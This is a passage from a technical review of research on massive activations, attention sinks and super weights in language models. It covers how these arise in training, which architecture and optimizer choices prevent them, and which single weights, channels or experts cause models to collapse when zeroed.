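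An exponent of −1/2 requires q = −1, which means that the push is inversely proportional to the activation. McClendon and colleagues chose q to match the measured exponents (−0.51 to −0.57), so the theory doesn't predict the λ^(−1/2) rule. But q = −1 also implies that, while decay is still negligible, |w| should grow at a rate proportional to 1/|w|, and therefore in proportion to the square root of time. Their measurements show this square-root growth.

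The dropped terms could also produce both patterns. If Adam's steps pointed in random directions, with no push along w, |w|² would gain η²|u|² at each step and lose about 2ηλ|w|² to decay. It would grow in proportion to time at first and then level off at η|u|²/(2λ), so |w| would again start by growing as the square root of time and end up proportional to λ^(−1/2). McClendon and colleagues measured the push and the decay directly and report that they balanced at the peak. This favours their explanation, but both effects could contribute.

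Adam also helps the large channels' weights grow. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients push these weights to grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the weight decay coefficient of 0.01, so without Adam's scaling they would shrink. With scaling, the push exceeds the decay in the large channels but stays near zero in randomly chosen ones.

The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the decline. In the 51M model, the weights that write to the massive activation kept growing after the peak, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5. The activation shrank because each unit of weight produced less of it (3.2, down from 4.2), and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

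Gu and colleagues found that raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.5 in their small models increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, although much stronger decay ruined training and eliminated the sinks. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns how large the activation becomes rather than how many heads have a sink.

### From many large channels to a few

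Training seems to control the sink token's overall size more than the size of any one channel. McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights that write to the largest channel of the 51M model, which raised the token's rms. After they resumed training for 300 steps, 73% of the excess was gone. When they produced the same excess by enlarging the top 16 channels together, training removed 71%. When they zeroed the largest channel's weights, training regrew the channel.

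They also tested whether the gradient at the sink token depends on the token's rms, as Chen and colleagues' bound suggests. When they removed any one of several large channels, the product of the gradient and the rms stayed nearly constant. But removing the largest channel changed the rms by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not changed.

As training continues, the sink token's squared length becomes concentrated in a few channels. In Pythia-410m, the top three account for 55% of it at step 16,000 and 99% by the end. They gain nearly three times as much squared length as the other channels lose, so the total also grows.

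McClendon and colleagues removed these channels at step 16,000 and measured the average attention to the first token. Removing any one of the three lowered it by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random channels had almost no effect. The three channels can therefore partly replace one another, much like the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. However, the test used a single text and did not measure the quality of the model's predictions.

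Removing the same three channels should do far more damage at the end of training. At step 16,000, the sink token keeps 45% of its squared length without them, so normalization makes its other channels only 1.5 times as large. In the finished model, it would keep 1%, and the other channels would become ten times as large. If this reasoning is right, a model could have massive activations for much of its training before it depends completely on a few channels.

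The main weakness of the life-cycle study is that its controlled experiments use a small model. McClendon and colleagues trained the 51M model on only about 2 billion tokens. The figures above imply that its massive activation was about 45 near the peak, less than half the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues use. Many of its other channels also had large activations, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few channels have far larger activations than the rest. The weight-decay results may therefore not apply to a model like Llama 2 7B. For the larger Pythia models, the study only analyses existing checkpoints.

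### Tracking weights and layers through training

All of this research tracks activations. No published study appears to follow a super weight or a cornerstone layer through pre-training and test the effect of removing it at successive checkpoints.

The closest evidence on how super weights grow comes from *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026), which examines the sizes of weights in Pythia-70m. At step 1, the largest weights are no larger than the overall distribution would suggest. By step 5,000, one weight has reached about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile. By the end of training it is 1.2, or 14 times the 99th percentile. The timing roughly matches the early lock-in of channels in Pythia-410m. But Ding identifies super weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues showed that large weights are often dispensable.

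In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues tracked a different kind of critical number, the learned scales and shifts in BERT's layer normalization. They trained a smaller BERT with eight layers and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The outliers began to separate from the other values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the model's loss and perplexity started to fall. They left open whether one change caused the other.

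In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) provide the closest evidence on layers. They measured how much neighbouring layers depend on one another in Pythia, OLMo and Amber, another family of open models. For two layers, they compared the later layer's output with and without the earlier one. For larger groups, they isolated the part of the last layer's output that appears only when every layer in the group is present. They then divided the result by the size of that output.

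| Model | Two layers: start | Two layers: end | Six layers: start | Six layers: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Groups of six layers hardly interact at the start of training, but by the end their joint effect can be larger than the last layer's actual output. This is possible because the calculation adds and subtracts several outputs. In all 35 comparisons, deleting the joint effect raised perplexity more than deleting a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-410m, the dependence becomes concentrated in a band of layers just above the bottom of the stack.

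This fits the idea that a model comes to rely on its early layers as later ones adapt to their output. However, the figures are averages over all groups of adjacent layers, and Kim and Lim did not look for single layers whose removal would collapse the model.

When a model starts to depend on its super weights could be tested directly without new training. OLMo's developers have released intermediate checkpoints, and Yu and colleagues list the positions of super weights in two OLMo models. Zeroing those weights at each checkpoint would show whether the dependence begins as soon as the massive activation appears or only later, when the other large channels have faded.

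## Design choices that strengthen or prevent them

Developers can change the parts of a model and its training that seem to produce massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. The paper's text gives 100 billion training tokens per model, but its listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) amount to 10 billion.

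The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads with an attention sink in 64-token texts, by the same 30% threshold that Gu and colleagues used.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU feed-forward sublayers | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward sublayers | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention sublayers only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
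| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
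| Fixed gate, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate computed from the position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate computed from the token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

### Feed-forward design and normalization

The GeLU version has no gate matrix and passes a single list of units through a smooth function similar to SiLU. The linear version reduces each feed-forward sublayer to one matrix, and the attention-only version replaces each feed-forward sublayer with another attention sublayer. Large activations form in all of these models, so the quadratic mechanism found in Llama isn't the only way to produce them. But in the linear and attention-only models, the activations build up gradually over several layers and reach less than a fifth of their size in the baseline. Such a model could have a large activation that no single weight creates.

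Sandwich normalization normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, so x becomes x + norm(f(norm(x))). If the learned scales were all 1, normalization would limit each output value to 64 in a model of this width, so an activation of 520 would need contributions from at least nine sublayers. The query-key variant keeps the output normalization but normalizes the input only for queries and keys, which reduces the largest activation to 92. Neither version raises perplexity, and both keep nearly as many sinks as the baseline.

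DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each channel separately:

output = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, the toy stream (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46). The small channels come out at 0.46 whether or not a large one is present, so a massive activation can't suppress them. The model's largest activation was only 153, yet its sink ratio rose to 61.0%. A model can therefore form attention sinks without massive activations.

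### Training settings

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, which fits the experiments by McClendon and colleagues. It also lowered the sink ratio and slightly raised perplexity.

Doubling the training data lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%, but the largest activation fell to 1,848. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks broadly track how well training has gone, while the size of the largest activation varies mostly independently.

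The size of the attention heads also matters. Reducing it from 128 channels to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1%, possibly because small heads have too few channels to separate the sink's key from the others. The change also shrank the attention sublayers as a whole. Using 512 small heads instead of 32 compensated for this, but the sink ratio was still only 11.0%, so head size itself affects the sink ratio.

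In another test, they counted the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose to 38,470. They take this as evidence that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. But they measured the ratio on 64-token texts, and these models had never been trained to predict anything so early in a text. The models' attention heads might behave differently on longer texts.

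### Giving attention heads a way to do nothing

If sinks absorb attention that a head doesn't need, a model with another way to discard it should form fewer of them. Gu and colleagues had already found that sinks disappear when a sigmoid replaces softmax, so that the attention weights no longer have to add up to one. A gate keeps softmax but multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

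gated output = head output × sigmoid(W h)

Here h is the current token's normalized vector and W is a learned matrix. A gate of 0.02 passes on only 2% of the output, regardless of which tokens the head attended to.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants. The table shows results for mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Its activation figures are averages of each layer's maximum, so they aren't directly comparable with those above.

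| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each channel of a head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to 0.5–1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that could never fall below 0.5 left sinks and massive activations almost intact, so it seems a gate must be able to close almost completely to remove them. The average gate value in the best model was 0.116. But the restricted gate still improved perplexity, so some of the benefit must come from something other than removing sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues point out that a gate adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

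The extra parameters don't explain the improvement either. The per-channel gate added about 200 million, while adding 400 million as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The gates increased running time by less than 2%.

In the gated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, too, sinks nearly disappeared only when the gate depended on the current vector and each head had at least one gate of its own. A gate that depends only on the token's position or embedding can't respond to the rest of the text.

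Gating worked less well in a smaller experiment. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that two models with 124 million parameters and only a gate still had a sink at the first token, one of them as large as the ordinary model's. A learned option to attend to no token, like the one in gpt-oss-20b, worked better, receiving 53% of the attention and leaving 0.7% at the first token. The effect of gating may depend on the gate's exact form or on the scale of training, and the results for these small models come from only one random seed.

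### Replacing large values or just suppressing them

Gates and sandwich normalization lower the largest activation without raising perplexity, but just capping large values can make training fail. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped every value in the residual stream. Training diverged with a cap of 100 or less. With a cap of 1,000, it finished with a slightly higher loss (1.970 instead of 1.964). With gated attention, the model could train with a cap of just 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.

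Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that DynamicTanh did not hurt performance, but in experiments by Qiu, Huang and colleagues it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, or about 29% higher perplexity. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh diverged at every rate they tried above 0.0005. Normalization may therefore allow higher learning rates than DynamicTanh does, an advantage that would not show up in a comparison at a low rate.

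Qiu, Huang and colleagues conclude that large values are useful because they make normalization shrink the other channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models can do without massive activations. Both can be true if a model can do without them once it has another way to shrink those channels.

Gated attention doesn't remove every kind of outlier. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800. The remaining outliers were mainly in what Qiu, Huang and colleagues call a residual sink, a channel that is large at almost every token, much like the outlier channels that Dettmers and colleagues described. In one larger model, the learned scale for such a channel was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others. The large value thus causes normalization to shrink the other channels, and the learned scale then reduces the large value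 itself to nearly zero.

Adding a gate after each normalization step lowered the largest activation further, to 430, and the loss to 1.951. Two released models show the same difference between the two kinds of outlier. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, and gpt-oss have no massive activations, but both still have residual sinks.

Massive activations may also have benefits that these comparisons don't measure. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that their growth during pre-training correlates closely with how well a model withstands small changes to its token embeddings. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it is a reason to test outlier-free models with such changes as well as on ordinary text.

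### Training a model without outliers

The methods above mostly change the architecture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, also changed the optimizer. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using three changes:

- **The Muon optimizer replaces Adam.** Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, making it equally strong in all the directions it contains. Rotating the gradient therefore rotates the update without changing its size, so no channel gets special treatment. In the earlier example, Adam turned the rotated gradient (0.71, 0.71) into a longer step, (1, 1). Muon would leave it at (0.71, 0.71).
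- **Normalization has one learned scale instead of one per channel.** This prevents it from amplifying particular channels.
- **A learned matrix follows the embedding.** It can spread large values in the embeddings over many channels.

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set. It is zero for a bell curve and would be about 2,000 if one value out of 2,000 were large and the rest were zero. The new model scored 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. The changes added about 2% overhead to training, and the model lost less accuracy when compressed to 4-bit numbers.

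Because Park and colleagues combined three changes, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports some separate tests in GPT-2 models. Using a single normalization scale did not remove the outliers, but replacing Adam with plain gradient descent did. Ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which, like Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size) and about 3 with plain gradient descent.

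This supports Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that Adam creates the outliers. Plain gradient descent's low score alone is weaker evidence, because that method usually trains language models less well, but Park and colleagues' model was trained on a trillion tokens. According to *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), outliers in a small model also grow more slowly with a lower learning rate or a larger value for the constant that Adam adds to the gradient's typical size before dividing by it.

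*TWEO* changes the training loss instead of the optimizer. It adds a term that discourages extreme values, which reduced them from more than 10,000 to less than 20 without any change to the architecture. Unlike the hard cap used in the failed runs, which just cuts off the values the model produces, this penalty gives the model a gradient towards solutions with smaller values.

### Are massive activations architecturally robust?

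*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests a different explanation, that massive activations exist only to reconcile two roles of the residual stream. The stream is both a workspace that sublayers keep changing and the place where the final answer accumulates. If this explanation is right, separating the roles should make massive activations unnecessary.

Vemula's design has a scratch stream D and an answer stream C, which start as the token's embedding and as zero. After each sublayer, they change as follows:

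D ← D − erased content + new output

C ← C + c × P(D)

The gate c lies between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that initially leaves D unchanged. Sublayers work mainly from D and can erase parts of it, but they can only add to C. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone.

The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. The channel ratio is the largest average channel magnitude divided by the median one. The first-token concentration is the leading channel's magnitude at the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

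| Stream | Channel ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two-stream model, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Same, with a stronger penalty on additions to C | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Two-stream model, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The answer stream still had an outlier, and the stronger penalty concentrated it further on the first token. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, which suggests the activations have a function.

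But the answer stream, C, may have copied its outlier from D, since C consists of processed copies of D and channel 22 is the leading channel in both. The design also keeps normalization at the input of each sublayer, so a large value in D can still shrink the other channels. The experiment therefore leaves in place the mechanism that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified.

It's also doubtful that these outliers are massive activations in the usual sense. A concentration of 1.01 means the ordinary model's leading channel was about as large at the first token as elsewhere. The channel ratio is a poor test because averaging over a text of 1,000 tokens would reduce a single value of 1,000 to about 1. Vemula used one seed per model, and the 290M models had higher perplexity than the 160M ones (about 56 versus 41), which suggests the larger models were undertrained.

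Vemula shows that one change to the residual stream fails to remove outliers. This doesn't contradict the results of Park and colleagues, who show that a different training recipe can remove them.

### Do single points of failure disappear too?

Nobody appears to have trained a model without massive activations and then removed its weights or layers one by one. The closest evidence comes from released models with unusual designs.

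Zeroing the rows that feed the units with the largest values collapses Llama models, but Oh and colleagues found that it did almost no harm to Gemma 2, which normalizes the outputs of its sublayers as well as their inputs. Phi-3-medium also withstood the test better than Phi-3 mini. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly zeroes outputs during training, may have made Phi-3-medium more robust. Removing the super experts of gpt-oss-20b also did almost no harm. These results suggest that a model can lack this kind of critical component, but each test removed only a few parts chosen for their large outputs.

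Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five models, including Gemma-2-9B, without effect. But one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, does have super weights, so the result is weak evidence about whether Gemma-2-9B has any.

A model with low outliers may still have critical components. The search by Yu and colleagues starts from a pair of spikes, so it would miss any critical weight in a model without them.

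The model may also have come to depend on a different part. In one experiment, Qiu, Huang and colleagues multiplied each channel by a learned factor just before normalization. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, because the factors could now create large values inside the normalization step. In a larger model of this kind, one factor reached 7.19. Resetting it to 1 might do serious damage, even though its importance would be hard to detect from the residual stream.

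A large activation isn't necessarily critical to a model's behaviour. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studied massive activations at image tokens in models that process both images and text, and found that suppressing them barely changed behaviour in eight of ten models.

Whether preventing outliers also prevents cornerstone layers probably depends on where the layers sit. A model without massive activations might have no later cornerstones like FFN 1 in Llama 3 8B. But massive activations don't explain why the two sublayers of layer 0 are cornerstones, so there is no clear reason to expect a model without outliers to survive losing those sublayers. Park and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so anyone could test this by skipping each sublayer in turn.

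## Do the findings hold across model families?

The nine models in Yu and colleagues' directory of super weights all date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed known super weights in five models, and all five broke down. They then zeroed the largest weights they could find in five models for which they had no super weight coordinates, and this had no effect.

### Repeating the removals

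The first five models gave these results. Perplexity is on Wikipedia text, and guessing scores 25% on ARC-Easy and 50% on WinoGrande.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
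| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

Mistral 7B is the cleanest case, because a single weight took it from 80.3% to chance.

OLMo-7B is the exception, because it kept nearly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy even though its perplexity was as bad as OLMo-1B's. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice scoring and the model's larger size, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large and fell to chance on the same test. A simpler possibility is that the removal was incomplete, since the directory lists four super weights for OLMo-7B and Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two. Zeroing all four would show whether the remaining two preserved the accuracy.

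Subramanian and colleagues credit their three coordinates for Llama 3 8B to Yu and colleagues, but neither the paper's directory nor the copy in Apple's *the super weight* includes that model. The three weights obviously matter, but without their positions, nobody can check whether they sit in layer 1, whose feed-forward sublayer is one of the model's cornerstones. Finding them there would provide the missing direct link between a super weight and a cornerstone.

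### Five models that lost only their largest weights

For the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues ranked the weights by size and zeroed two of the largest in the down-projections. The models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% and accuracy by less than half a point.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the collapse does not apply to all language models. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that size doesn't identify a super weight, because a large weight on an ordinary unit adds little. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did nothing, although they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues did not run the activation search needed to determine whether the five models they tested have super weights. Trying the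 size ranking on the five models with known super weights would also have shown how often it finds them. It would probably have failed in Llama-7B, where some dispensable weights are larger than the super weight.

There is good evidence that the size ranking picked the wrong weights in Llama-3.2-1B. Su, Li and colleagues found four super weights in that model, all fed by one unit, and Qin and colleagues collapsed the instruction-tuned version by zeroing four down-projection outputs. In Qin and colleagues' tests, zeroing any one of the four outputs raised perplexity by at least 1%, and zeroing any two raised it by about 6% or more. Subramanian and colleagues measured a perplexity of 11.96 both before and after removing the weights they had picked. If the base model behaves like the tuned one, they can't have disabled any of the four outputs.

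Three of the other models look similar, to varying degrees. Removing four outputs also collapses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Removing only three collapses a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raising its perplexity from 17.6 to about 281,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is a weaker case, because removing 11 outputs raised its perplexity only to 401. Qin and colleagues did not test any Gemma 2 models.

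One experiment could reconcile the two sets of results. Researchers could run the activation search on the same five checkpoints until no paired spikes remain, then zero the weights it finds, first singly and then in every combination. As a control, they could zero ordinary weights fed by the same units. If Llama-3.2-1B stays fluent until the fourth weight is zeroed, both studies are right about it: the largest weights are dispensable and no single weight causes collapse, but removing four together does. If zeroing all four does little, the collapse that Qin and colleagues reported must come from something else in those outputs.

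Llama 3.1 8B still worked after losing its largest weights, but it does depend heavily on at least one attention head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing head 29 in layer 1 lowered the model's accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2% on GSM8K and from 68.0% to 23.2% on MMLU, but didn't affect its performance on a rhyming test. Removing head 31 in the same layer lowered GSM8K accuracy just as much but left MMLU at 67.8%.

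This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, who skipped the entire attention sublayer of layer 1 in the closely related Llama 3 8B and found that it was not a cornerstone. Perhaps the heads partly cancel one another, so that removing one does more damage than removing them all. Or the two models may differ more than expected, despite their similar names. Removing the head alone and then the whole sublayer from the same model would distinguish between these explanations.

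### Models that survive without their massive activations

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment of Sun, Chen and colleagues, which zeroes massive activations rather than weights, on a much wider range of models. These are some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
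|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

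GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 changed by less than 1%, and OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations to remove.

Two of the models that survived the size test, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, collapse here, while Gemma 2 9B barely changes. I therefore expect the activation search to find critical weights in the Llama models but not in Gemma 2 9B, though this is a guess until someone runs the search.

The table also suggests that a model's family is a poor guide to whether it will collapse. OLMo-7B collapses, but its successor has no massive activations to zero. Gemma 3 4B degrades badly, while the smaller and larger Gemma 3 models hardly change. The size of the activations doesn't predict the damage either. In Gemma 3 models they can exceed 65,504, the largest value a common 16-bit number format can hold, yet zeroing them barely affects the 12B model. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell harmful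 cases from harmless ones in advance. The nearest thing to a pattern is that models tend to collapse if their massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and drop sharply at the end, though Gemma 7B is an exception.

That pattern may reflect the experiment as much as the models, because the activations are zeroed only where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, they then stay near zero because the middle layers add almost nothing to them. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activation grows in several steps, so the later steps can build it up again after it is zeroed at the first. A small rise in perplexity could therefore mean either that the model doesn't need the activation or that later layers rebuilt it. Holding the channel near zero in every layer would distinguish between these explanations.

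Either way, a model that builds the value in stages is less likely to have one fatal weight.

### The same positions for every text

Yu and colleagues located their super weights with a single prompt, so a different text might have identified different weights. Subramanian and colleagues checked this in OLMo-1B by running 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recording which down-projection weights produced the largest spikes for each passage. Nine weight positions appeared in all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent appeared in 633, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The set stabilized after about 100 passages.

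This consistency is strong evidence that the spikes belong to the model and not to the prompt, but weaker evidence that all nine weights matter. The nine are spread over layers 1 to 12, whereas the directory lists two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. Subramanian and colleagues also did not zero the nine one at a time. We should expect consistent spikes in later layers anyway, because the sublayers there receive nearly the same vector for the first token whatever the text.

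The other search methods are about as stable. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons with news, biographies and encyclopedia text in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish, provided the passage had more than ten tokens. Ali and colleagues recovered the two super experts that Su, Li and colleagues had reported in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The stronger one peaked at 1,432 on general text and 1,304 on grade-school mathematics.

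### After instruction tuning

Super weights also seem to keep their positions after pre-training. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat as in the base models. Qin and colleagues report that critical neurons keep their positions through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that removing them still breaks the model. The same holds for the super experts that Su, Li and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

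The number of neurons that must be removed to cause a collapse is less stable. Qin and colleagues had to remove seven from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but only three from the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Those three could still all be among the seven, if further training made the model more dependent on some of them.

Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They attached those matrices only to the attention sublayers, so the super weights, which are in the down-projections, could not change. They report that the super weights hardly changed, but for this reason the result isn't evidence of persistence.

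### Mixture-of-experts models

Wesel, writing for the company Ceramic in September 2025, concluded that newer models are getting harder to break. Wesel found candidate super weights in every mixture-of-experts model tested, but zeroing them made only the Qwen3 model incoherent. Its three weights are in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified.

How the damaged model fails depends on the sampling settings. Wesel's samples of broken text were generated with unusually random token choice. At ordinary settings, the model often ended its reply at once. Su, Li and colleagues saw endless repetition instead. Because these failures affect the end of a text in opposite ways, neither is much evidence for a specific role for these weights.

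Research papers support part of Wesel's conclusion. Ali and colleagues found no super experts in Moonlight, one of the models on Wesel's list, or in OLMoE. Moonlight's activations grow smoothly from layer to layer. OLMoE's residual stream is about a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so a test with a fixed threshold could never flag anything in it. When they adjusted the test for scale, it flagged one expert in layer 1, but removing that expert lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points more than removing a random one.

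DeepSeek-V2-Lite is different. Removing its strongest super expert lowered its score on nine tests by 5.2 points compared with removing a random expert from the same layer, and removing both super experts lowered it by 8.9. One expert out of 1,664 therefore accounts for most of the loss, although the model is far from collapse. Perplexity hardly reflected the damage, rising only from 9.45 to 9.76 when the strongest expert was removed.

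Wesel offers two possible explanations for why Qwen3 has super experts and Moonlight doesn't. The first concerns the penalty that mixture-of-experts models normally receive during training for overusing any expert. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's penalty lets individual experts specialize more because it applies across a very large batch of text. This can't fully explain the difference if Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both older, also have super experts. Wesel also suggests that Moonlight has none because it was trained with Muon, the optimizer that Park and colleagues used for their outlier-free model. The smooth growth that Ali and colleagues observed fits this explanation, but Moonlight and Qwen3 differ in many other ways.

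### Built-in sinks and gates

Models that let attention heads attend to nothing should depend less on massive activations. Only Aleksandrov and colleagues have run a removal test on a large model of this kind. They removed two super experts from gpt-oss-20b without harming it.

Researchers disagree on whether gpt-oss-20b has massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found none, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the model still has them at the first token, along with attention sinks in its middle layers. It attributes this to the built-in option having no value vector, so the option absorbs attention but can't supply the constant output that a sink token adds to the stream. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* finds that 34 to 48% of attention goes to the built-in option, which leaves more than half for real tokens. The disagreement may be over how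 large a value must be to count as massive. DeepSeek-V4 also has a built-in option, and its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

The evidence on gated attention covers only activations. In the ungated model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained, the feed-forward sublayer of the sixth layer produced the massive activations in one step. With a gate on each head's output, large values built up gradually with depth. That makes it less likely that removing a single weight would collapse the model, but nobody seems to have tried removing weights from a gated model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that the main gating results come from a 15-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that companies now deploy models with different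 designs and context lengths.

### Beyond the standard transformer

Mamba reads text in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. It has no attention, and so no attention sinks, but it still depends on outliers. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) reports that removing the outlier channels throughout Mamba-130m lowered its LAMBADA score from 44.3% to zero, and that removing them only at the matrix that takes in each layer's input also lowered it to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter version fell from 69.2% to 7.5%, though it kept most of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag. Because these are whole channels rather than single weights, the results are most comparable to those of Dettmers and colleagues, not to the super-weight results.

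Massive activations don't require attention either. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* found them in a simple network that reads handwritten digits and in an image-recognition network, where they built up gradually. The paper also zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, which reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same in a small vision transformer reduced accuracy less, from 71.9% to 59.4%. Zeroing random activations made almost no difference in either model.

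Diffusion language models may be more robust. They start from masked text and fill it in over many passes, and every token can attend to tokens on both sides. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the sinks move as the text fills in for two of the three models it examined. A sink that moves can't depend on the first token's isolation in the way Llama's does. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that masking the strongest sinks causes only small losses. However, masking a token is different from deleting a weight, so this result doesn't show whether these models would survive the loss of a super weight.

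### Results by family

The table lists the removal tests. "Outputs" are the down-projection outputs that Qin and colleagues call neurons, and "not reported" means the researchers removed the components only as a group.

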